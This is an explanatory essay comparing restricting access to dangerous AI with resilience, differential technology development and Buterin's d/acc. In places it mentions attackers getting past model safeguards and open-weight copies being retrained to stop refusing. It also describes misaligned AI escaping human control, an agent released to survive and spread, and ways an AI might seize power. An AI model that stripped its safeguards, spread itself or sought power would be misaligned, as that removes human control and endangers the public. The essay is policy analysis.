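# Defensive acceleration and differential technology development as alternatives to restricting AI access

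## Two responses to dangerous AI: restricting access and building defenses

Artificial intelligence may soon let small groups carry out cyberattacks or start epidemics on a scale that until now required experts or governments. One broad response is denial, which many writers call nonproliferation and which means preventing would-be attackers from obtaining dangerous AI. The other is to build resilience, a society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whoever holds the technology. Proposals for building resilience include differential technology development, which concerns the order in which technologies arrive, and defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", a program for speeding up protective technologies.

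### The shared premise

Supporters of denial and supporters of resilience mostly agree about the threat. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan warned that small groups without special training may now be able to acquire capabilities that once belonged to armies and large states. An attacker could have hundreds or thousands of AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little supervision) simultaneously search a bank's or a utility's systems for flaws. A novice could get expert-level help with making a biological weapon.

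In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner breaks the worry into four steps. AI is improving in fields such as coding and scientific research. At some point those skills could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Enough people want to do this that some will try. Society currently cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. Toner accepts all four steps but rejects the conclusion many people draw from them, that only strict and lasting denial of access can manage the risk.

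The evidence for the premise is stronger in computing than in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) in real software. It also reports that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations. In biology, it reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This is weaker evidence, and a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The review finds it hard to judge how much of an obstacle these remain. Still, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and the British and American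 government institutes that assess AI now consider a major attack of this sort a credible concern.

### Denial and its three means

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the clearest recent case for denial. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper takes as its model the long effort to keep uranium, nerve-agent ingredients and dangerous microbes from terrorists and small hostile states, and it proposes three ways to keep AI from them too.

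Compute security concerns the specialized chips that advanced AI needs in large numbers and that few companies can make. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests. They would require sellers to obtain a license that identifies each high-end chip, its buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centers to check that the chips are still there. New low-level software could let a chip estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and shut itself down if it is in the wrong country.

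Information security aims to prevent theft and leaks, mainly of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model can do. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer's knowledge. The proposed measures include strict limits on which employees can access the weights, programs to catch disloyal insiders, and an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. The three authors want protection only against well-funded terrorist groups. They think protection against the most capable states would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

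AI safeguards (which the paper calls "AI security") apply to models that the public can use. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that a virologist with a legitimate project gets help that an anonymous user does not. Hendrycks and colleagues point to systems whose safeguards withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past them. Bengio and colleagues write that developers have made progress, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Neither group expects any single safeguard to hold, and both recommend layering several.

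The United States tried a blunt restriction on AI access in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. The department ended the restrictions on June 30 after a review of national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Nationality is a poor guide to who is planning an attack, and for 18 days the order kept many people who were not planning one from using the models. The order did show that a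 government can close off a model overnight when the model runs only on its developer's computers.

### Open-weight models

No government can do that to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's computers. The company can watch for suspicious requests, ban a customer, fix a faulty safeguard for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, users run their own copy on their own or rented machines, and the developer can't see what they do with it. They can also retrain the copy on new examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

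Publishing a model's files is irreversible because people who have saved copies can keep and share them. Websites that host the files can delete them, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still get a copy from someone who saved one. Developers can issue a safer version but cannot make people switch to it. The most promising precaution is to remove dangerous material from the training data. This resists later tampering about ten times as well as defenses added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

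There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let researchers and small companies build on work they could never afford to repeat. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patient records there. Speakers of a minority language can adapt a model to their language when no large company would do it for them.

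Open-weight models matter so much to the debate over restricting access because they are close behind the best closed models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months in July 2026, and adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. American rules on American companies therefore cover only part of the problem. China's intentions are unsettled. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and control" in a July 2026 speech, while Chinese companies kept publishing weights.

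### The offense-defense balance

Whether the spread of a capability is dangerous depends on who gains more from it. Suppose a shop starts selling a cheap gadget that shows which front doors in a street have weak locks. Burglars and householders can both buy it. If better locks are cheap and take an afternoon to fit, the street soon ends up safer than before, but if they take a year to arrive, burglars have that long to exploit the weak ones. The offense-defense balance is the degree to which a technology favors attackers or defenders. It depends on how quickly and cheaply defenders can act as well as on the technology itself, and it can change as both sides devote more resources to the contest.

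The best argument for denial rests on this balance. Hendrycks and his co-authors hold that attackers have a large and lasting advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. A virus keeps copying itself while scientists look for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Power and water systems often run for years or decades on software with known flaws, because operators cannot interrupt service to install a fix or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Defenders have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. Societies usually adapt to a new danger after it has caused some harm, but that is a bad plan if the first harm is an engineered pandemic. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore conclude that a technology should spread widely if it favors defenders, but not if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They consider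 the question open when a technology favors attackers but the harm stays local.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a counterexample from software in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that automatically search for vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. These programs have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, with a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping and search websites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

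Both accounts seem right about the cases they use. New defenses can quickly reach a web browser that updates itself every few weeks, but they take much longer to reach a water plant with 20-year-old software. Defense looks harder still in biology, where Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. They consider the question undecided for cyberattacks. They also warn that research on defensive tools can help attackers.

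### Resilience and its stages

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as anything that reduces the expected harm from an AI system while its capabilities and the number of people who have it stay fixed. A society becomes more resilient as it keeps getting better at adapting. Restricting access is not adaptation under this definition, because it changes how many people have the system.

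Resilience measures work at different stages of an attack. Bengio and colleagues distinguish resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards so that the next one does less damage. They place early detection under absorbing, but it is useful to treat it separately because people can't contain an outbreak or intrusion until someone notices it. Most of the examples below come from their review, and most predate modern AI.

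| Stage | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences | Users log in with more than one proof of identity; operators look for flaws and repair them |
| Detect | Early-warning networks look for signs of an outbreak | Software flags unusual activity on a network |
| Withstand | Contact tracing and quarantine slow the spread | Operators isolate infected machines while backup systems keep essential services running |
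| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment allow a fast medical response | Staff rebuild systems from offline copies without paying a ransom |

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this approach because it does not depend on one barrier. They call denial brittle because a single technical advance that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defenses. Many of the measures in the table would also help against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals, so money spent on them would not be wasted if the AI threat turned out to be smaller than people fear.

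Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well most resilience measures work against AI-enabled attacks, and describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested. A failure in one system can also undo good preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline employees could not get to work by road or rail. Because everyone benefits from resilience, any one company or agency has reason to spend too little on it.

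### Misuse and misaligned AI

Besides the danger from people who use AI as a tool, there is a danger from AI systems that themselves act against human interests. An AI system is misaligned if it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. In the worst case, such systems could come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities to operate outside human control in this way but were improving in relevant areas.

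The two dangers can overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a person who deliberately releases an AI agent with instructions to survive and spread, and they would deny that person access, as they would a terrorist. To address the risk of automated AI research outrunning its safeguards, they rely on deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects. Denying terrorists access would not stop a model from misbehaving inside the company that built it.

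Defenses against misuse do not always work as well against misalignment, either. A stockpile of masks helps against an engineered virus whether a person or an AI system released it, but software that relies on AI to guard a network is much less reassuring if that AI may itself be misaligned. Toner argues for resilience only against misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident in resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they analyze misuse and misalignment separately but recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks.

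### A choice of emphasis

The two camps disagree less about misuse than their slogans suggest. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and value it for giving governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, though Toner describes them as wanting to block access indefinitely. Toner welcomes the current pattern in which the most advanced models stay private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She adds that many advocates of denying access, if pressed, turn out to want only a delay of a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and they consider chip export controls a modest step.

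The remaining dispute is over how long access restrictions can work and how much to sacrifice for them. Toner expects them to become more invasive and less effective over time, because the cost of reproducing any given capability falls quickly. But she also writes that if AI advances very fast, defenses may come too late to prevent enormous damage.

Governments may also lean toward denial, even where the case for resilience is good, because denial is easier to carry out. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, while resilience needs legislation, money and the cooperation of many agencies, hospitals and utilities. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favor resilience, concede that the American government's record at such work has been poor.

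## Differential technology development: changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development treats denying access and building resilience as two ways to change the order in which technologies arrive. Denying access delays when attackers get a dangerous technology, while building resilience gets defenses ready sooner. The idea is more than 20 years old and began as an argument about the limits of bans.

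### Bostrom's principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. Bostrom argued that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a technology that would be very profitable and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. Governments can still influence how fast technologies develop and which come first, so Bostrom recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially technologies that reduce the hazards of others. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

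In the same paper, Bostrom also made a case for denying access. He imagined that a laboratory had built a device that could assemble almost any object atom by atom, and that destructive machines were easier to design than defenses against them. He would keep the device from spreading until the defenses were in place. Ideally, countries would agree to regulation and monitoring, but he accepted military action against any that refused.

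The earlier paper referred to slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote instead of slowing their "development", and singled out those that raise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's outline, reproduces the book's wording. Bostrom used much the same definition in 2019 when he set out his vulnerable world hypothesis. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, later drew on the idea for d/acc. According to *Differential progress*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Bostrom originally offered the principle as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

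### Four classes of technology

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted Bostrom's idea for people who fund and regulate research. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues write that most earlier work on responsible innovation tried to shape one technology at a time. They look at how technologies affect one another, and propose changing when technologies arrive relative to each other so that some reduce the risks of others. Their main precedent is climate policy, which favors low-emission energy.

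*Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, a post announcing the paper, defines four classes of technology. A risk-increasing technology does slow, unnoticed harm or could cause a catastrophe. A safety technology modifies a risk-increasing technology so that it does less harm. A defensive technology lowers the risk without changing the risk-increasing technology. A substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk. The principle is to delay risk-increasing technologies and advance the other three classes.

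Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors, gives real cases in a later chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*. One example of delay is the 1995 United Nations protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, which came into force in 1998, before any army had used such weapons in battle. Interest in blinding lasers has stayed low, although weapons that only dazzle people may get around the ban.

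As an example of safety technology, Sandberg cites permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to make it harder for a thief or a rogue officer to set one off. The armed forces resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and the code may at one time have been a row of zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often do little if engineers add them late, so the order of work also matters within a single project.

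New forms of encryption are a clear example of a defensive technology. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so before anyone has built one, cryptographers are introducing methods that should withstand it. This defense doesn't require anyone to modify or slow down the quantum computer.

Solar power is a substitute for fossil fuels that its supporters kept improving for decades while it was too expensive to compete. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total volume shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. Cheaper modules sell faster, which brings the next doubling sooner, so early support had effects far beyond the modules it paid for. The October 2022 version of *Differential technology development* claims that the principle can help even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. Solar power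 fits this claim, because fossil fuels were in use all over the world long before solar power became cheap.

### Why timing matters even if everything gets built

Bostrom has also proposed a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless research more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is technically possible. If that is right, no policy can permanently prevent a dangerous technology from being developed, but the order in which technologies arrive still matters.

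Suppose a tool for designing pandemic viruses becomes widely available in 2032, and a defense can be developed that would stop any such virus. If the defense is ready in 2030, attackers never have the tool while the world is unprotected. If it is ready in 2034, they have two years to use the tool before the defense arrives. If the chance of a successful attack is 10% in each of those years, the chance of at least one is 19%. Both technologies exist by 2035 in either case, so the added risk comes from the order in which they arrive.

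Developing the defense two years sooner or the tool two years later would close the gap. If all research took twice as long, the gap would instead grow to four years, and the chance of an attack would rise to 34%.

Sandberg gives a historical version of this argument. Europeans began crossing oceans before they had vaccines, but there was no strong reason for that order. Written records show people in China inoculating against smallpox in 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older. Sandberg argues that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

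### Slowing as part of the principle

Differential technology development is therefore compatible with denial. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, Sandbrink, the paper's lead author, applied the idea to biology by asking whether the world can hold off on the ability to create pandemics until it can reliably contain them. The current summary of the 2022 paper, revised in December 2023, goes further than the original by including a possible need to "delay or halt" some technologies.

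A funder who turns down a dangerous project may delay a capability for everyone, whereas denial keeps it from some people after others already have it. In practice, delay and denial often overlap. A company that gives its newest model only to selected customers denies it to everyone else and also delays the day when the model's abilities are common.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for slowing the expansion of a risky technology. In its model, a company learns how dangerous a technology is partly by expanding it and partly by waiting, and it cannot undo an expansion. The company gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly, so it has reason to expand too fast. A regulator oversees the company but does not know everything the company knows. The paper proves that the regulator can guarantee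 the best worst-case outcome by limiting how much the technology may grow in each period and revising the limit as evidence comes in. It adds that the result still holds when waiting also gives people time to develop protections.

Slowing can backfire if those protections are slow to improve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models AI development under several possible rules, including one that keeps risk below a ceiling at every moment. When safety research is a quarter as productive as the model's standard estimate, this rule raises the total chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because people live with a smaller danger for many more months. Under the same conditions, a pause that lets safety research continue lowers the chance by about 20 points. Which rules help depends heavily on assumptions about how safety research works, but the comparison supports Bostrom's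 preference for changing the order of technologies over slowing all of them.

### Who could apply it, and when

According to Sandbrink and colleagues, differential technology development requires that someone can anticipate a technology's effects, or at least identify them once they appear, and that someone can change its timing. They find that both are "sometimes viable", and think the principle could inform the choices of government research funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies with social-responsibility programs. The revised summary presents it as one way to generate options, which decision-makers should weigh against other concerns.

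Sandberg is more specific about where acceleration is likely to work. The protective technology should act directly on the danger, as a method for reversing a genetic change does. It should also build on existing core technology, since wholly new tools may take too long or fail. Neglected fields are promising because early funding produces the most progress there, and Sandberg thinks a lack of glamour is often a good sign.

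Acceleration also needs less agreement than delay. If ten laboratories can each release a dangerous organism, all ten must hold back, and one mistaken judgment is enough to cause the harm. A vaccine needs only one foundation to pay for it, even if nine others that could have done so misjudge its value.

### Predicting which technologies will protect people

The principle is of little use if nobody can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. The scientist Michael Nielsen makes this objection in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Many analysts feared that Ronald Reagan's planned "Star Wars" missile shield, though it looked defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might help governments and companies control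 people. Bostrom has listed some forms of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) among the technologies to avoid, while others see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change.

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended pursuing surveillance vigorously and developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, early, because both could reduce other dangers. But Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as an example of differential technology development, and expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

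Experts have made similar mistakes with much narrower inventions. In the 1960s, Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that research on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value, and censors let him publish his work. American engineers later used his book in designing the stealth bomber.

Sandberg argues that prediction is often but not always unreliable. A technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from its defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Physicists could tell before anyone had built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies a similar test to the CRISPR-based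 gene drive, a technique he proposed for spreading a genetic change through a wild species. He judges that it favors defense because it takes generations to spread, is easy to detect by sequencing, and can be overwritten with another gene drive.

These replies work for narrow technologies and much less well for general-purpose ones, as Sandberg concedes. AI as a whole is about as general as a technology can be. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note from the research organization Forethought, deals with this by sorting capabilities within AI, so that developers would speed up the helpful ones relative to the dangerous ones. Nielsen also keeps the principle. He considers fire-resistant building materials and aircraft safety clear examples of it, and wants independent and varied evaluators to reassess harder cases regularly. That seems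 right, and it suggests starting with the narrow cases, because a funder who wrongly backs a useless air filter loses some money, while one who wrongly speeds up a general technology may arm an attacker.

### Research that helps both sides

Even when funders correctly predict a technology's effects, it may help both attackers and defenders. Sandbrink notes that scientists in gene therapy, cancer research and vaccine development engineer viruses to deliver treatments, and that some of their methods would also work on viruses that could cause a pandemic. The Soviet biological weapons program tested genetic changes on a harmless relative of the smallpox virus so that it could transfer them to smallpox. Funders therefore cannot assume that all vaccine research is defensive.

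Bostrom's answer in 2002 was to call a development neutral if it helps offense and defense equally, unless a responsible country makes it and gains an advantage over its enemies. That gives research funders little guidance. Sandbrink's doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), offers a more practical approach by comparing projects instead of whole fields. Funders would score virology proposals for potential misuse and use the scores to break ties between projects on the edge of being funded. Researchers would then have a reason to propose the safer of two methods. For example, some scientists have suggested vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals on an engineered virus, and Sandberg points out that a delivery method without a virus could achieve the same end with less risk. A tiebreaker would not stop a dangerous project that reviewers rated highly, though, so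 those projects still need direct oversight.

Esvelt offers a numerical way to judge such cases, using the example of the search for unknown animal viruses that could cause pandemics. Scientists hope that finding these viruses will help prevent outbreaks. Esvelt estimates that there are probably hundreds of them, so any given one has perhaps a 1% chance of jumping to humans this century. Publishing its genome would allow tens of thousands of trained people to build it. If the chance that one of them releases it is 1% a year, a deliberate pandemic becomes likely within the century, and Esvelt concludes that the search would kill about 100 times as many people as it saved. The 1% a year is a guess, but on Esvelt's other assumptions, the harm would outweigh the benefit at any chance above about one in 10,000 a year.

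### Whether policy can change the order

Governments can only partly control the order in which technologies arrive, because some technologies depend on others. Nobody could build a telescope without clear glass, or an airplane without an engine that was powerful for its weight. A defense may also depend on the threat it counters, in which case delaying the threat delays the defense too.

But many technologies do not depend on each other in this way, and Sandberg gives evidence that money and effort can change when they arrive. He estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more each. Both projects consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race, so they are poor models for a vaccine program, and solar power is a better one. Economists have a similar idea, "directed technological change",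 which they have recently applied to climate policy and to AI's effect on work. *Directed technological change* (2025), a history of the idea, describes technical, political and moral limits to steering technology.

Attempts to slow technologies have a more mixed record. None of the bans that Sandberg reviews was completely effective, but Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s, the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but code was too easy to copy and send abroad.

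Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if some people get around it, just as a house lock is worth fitting even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen's example of a strong lock is ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. By Sandberg's criteria, governments have a fair chance of delaying the production of advanced AI chips, because it requires these machines and enormous factories. They have much less chance of delaying the spread of a published AI model, because anyone can copy the file, as with encryption software.

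## Buterin's d/acc: defense without central control

Vitalik Buterin's program of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, adds to differential technology development the political condition that defenses should not require people to give more power to a central authority. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay he published a month after the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto praising technology and free markets.

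### Why profit is a poor guide

Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology. He thinks delaying it by even a decade does great harm, and points out that life expectancy rose so much over the past century that the world wars look like brief dips on the chart. But he doesn't expect profit to lead companies to the most useful technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to protect it, and he likewise credits cheap solar power to people's concern about the climate.

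Michael Nielsen largely agrees in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), but observes that Buterin never explains in his essay how to change markets so that safety is profitable. The makers of Covid-19 vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much, presumably because other companies would then have more reason to prepare for the next pandemic.

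Buterin also distrusts many plans for making AI safe, because they rely on giving "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. Shortly before he wrote this, OpenAI's five-member board had tried to fire the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, based on information it kept secret. AI could make such concentrated power more dangerous. Emperors could never watch all their subjects, but OpenAI was already serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees. Buterin fears that a ruling group of that size could use similar technology to control a whole country. Replacing soldiers with robots would also remove a limit on rulers' power, because human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

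### Easy defense and free government

Buterin's main political claim is that places that are easy to defend tend to have freer governments. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. Buterin credits its survival partly to skillful politics and partly to its mountains. Mountains also protected the self-governing communities of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia. The Eurasian steppe had no such barriers, and he considers its history an example of bad government. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight one another until the strongest takes over.

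Buterin wants technology to protect everyone the way mountains protected the Swiss. He also argues that better defenses would reduce the need for punishment, which groups without a central authority struggle to carry out, though they can reward people fairly well. If computers are more secure, for instance, the police need to invade fewer people's privacy to catch hackers. He came to this view while advising Gitcoin Grants, which divides money among online projects according to how many people donate to them and how much they give. Some of the money was going to controversial social-media personalities, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, but many users hated the idea.

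### The four fields

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four fields. Two are physical: large-scale defense, which includes infrastructure and weapons such as missile interceptors, and biological defense. The other two are digital, and he separates them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Stopping a thief from breaking into an online account is cyber defense, because everyone agrees that the thief is in the wrong. Helping readers judge a misleading political post is information defense, because people agree much less about whether the post's author, who may sincerely believe it, is in the wrong.

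Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is an especially underrated part of large-scale defense. He expects that broken supply chains would kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts and initial radiation. Tools that let a town manage for a time without distant suppliers could therefore save many lives, and would be of little use to an attacker.

His biological examples include air filters, which Balvi, a fund he helped start, has supported in several countries. Filters remove viruses from a room without anyone having to identify them first. Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) describes a scenario set in 2042 in which most buildings have good filters and many people carry a pocket air tester. When a new virus appears, an assumed 60% of people (the figure does not come from a trial) wear a mask if the tester detects it and stay home if they are infected. Each infected person then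 infects fewer than one other on average, and the epidemic dies out in two months without government compulsion.

For cyber defense, Buterin favors zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A website that wants to keep out fake accounts could ask visitors to prove they hold a valid passport. Each visitor's device would use the passport's digital signature to produce the proof, and the website would never learn the visitor's name.

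Buterin's leading example of information defense is Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that attaches users' corrections to misleading posts. The algorithm selects notes that users from across the political spectrum rate as helpful, so a large group on one side cannot simply outvote the other.

### Legal liability for AI

None of the four fields solved what Buterin called the "big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI. He didn't trust a single world body to build it. He also doubted that competition among many AI systems would keep any one from dominating, since the strongest might improve itself too fast for the others to catch up. In the long term, he hoped to join people and AI more closely, first through better tools and later through brain-computer interfaces.

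Critics replied that building defenses would take too long. They argued that if AI matched humans in three years and far surpassed them three years later, governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay, so in his 2025 essay he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might be only five years away.

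Buterin wanted rules that would not go out of date quickly. California's bill SB-1047 would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin also expected governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Buterin's first proposal was legal liability, which lets victims sue for the harm an AI system causes. He would start with users, because they decide what to do with a system. Users would then prefer AI that closely follows their instructions over AI that pursues its own goals. Many users could not pay for the damage from a disaster, so he would also extend liability to companies that offer AI as a service or develop it.

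More unusually, he suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over to do catastrophic harm. If an AI system hacked a university's DNA synthesizer and used it to make a virus, victims could sue the university. Every laboratory and power company would then have a financial reason to secure its machines, whether or not it used AI itself. This suits d/acc because it rewards defense without restricting who may have an AI model. But no university could pay the damages from a pandemic, so the rule would have to prevent the harm in advance, perhaps through insurers that refused to cover careless laboratories. Buterin also admits that liability in general would do little to restrain armies.

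### The soft pause

If liability seemed too weak, Buterin would add the ability to impose a "soft pause" that cuts the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. A month-long computation would then take between ten months and about eight years using the same share of the remaining computing power.

One way to build the switch would be to put a secure component in every new industrial AI chip. The chip would stop working unless it received a digital signature each week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's chips while keeping another's running. Consumer devices would be exempt.

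Buterin keeps the pause in reserve because defenses take time to build, and he thinks a year of urgent work could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. He calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because whatever a supercomputer can do now, a laptop can probably do five years later. Defenses would have to be ready by then. He matches them to the ways an AI might seize power: cyber defense if it hacks computers, biological defense if it releases a plague, and information defense if it manipulates people. In a 2025 reply to "AI 2027", a scenario of rapid progress toward superhuman AI, he argued that such defenses could work much better than the scenario assumed.

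The soft pause also differs from denial because it would limit everyone equally. Buterin criticizes export controls for assuming that one side is trustworthy and the other is not. For his 2023 essay, he polled social-media users on whether they would prefer one organization to monopolize advanced AI for a decade or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose to wait in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls are weak evidence of general public opinion because, as Nielsen points out, Buterin's followers tend to be people who like decentralized alternatives to government money.

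The pause would still create a powerful form of central control. Every chip would need signatures from all three bodies, so any one of them could stop most of the world's AI computing by refusing to sign, or could demand something in return for signing. The all-or-nothing design prevents favoritism but not this kind of blackmail. Chips sold before the scheme began would lack the component, so the scheme would have to start years before anyone needed it.

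Buterin has kept to this proposal. In March 2026, he opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt AI data center construction and said he preferred a way to cut computing power by 90–99%, according to Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data Centres* (2026).

### Sanctuary technologies and the race for a lead

The same month, Buterin gave his political aims a new name, "sanctuary technologies". On March 3 he urged Ethereum's developers to see themselves as part of a wider movement building these free and open-source tools, which help people live and work together despite outside pressure. According to *Beyond DeFi* (2026), he hoped these tools would reduce what people stand to lose in struggles for power. For example, people have less reason to fear losing an election if their savings and private messages are safe whichever party governs. Blockchain Commons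 reports that the Ethereum Foundation adopted the idea ten days later in a 38-page mandate.

In the announcement, Buterin admitted that Ethereum had played "a very limited role in making people's lives better", as quoted in Bankless' *Vitalik: Ethereum Should Be "Sanctuary Tech"*. According to Live Bitcoin News, he named Starlink's satellite internet, the messaging app Signal, Community Notes, and open AI models run on people's own machines as technologies that had done more.

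In November 2026 Buterin applied his distrust of central power to AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended an option called Plan C, in which safety-minded companies race ahead of their rivals, pause just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) responds with an idea from Alexander's earlier writing. Reasoned debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin considers a race for the lead closer to violence, since any company can believe that it is the good one. Alexander does not consider Plan C ideal, and Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) notes that Alexander still supports calls for a global pause.

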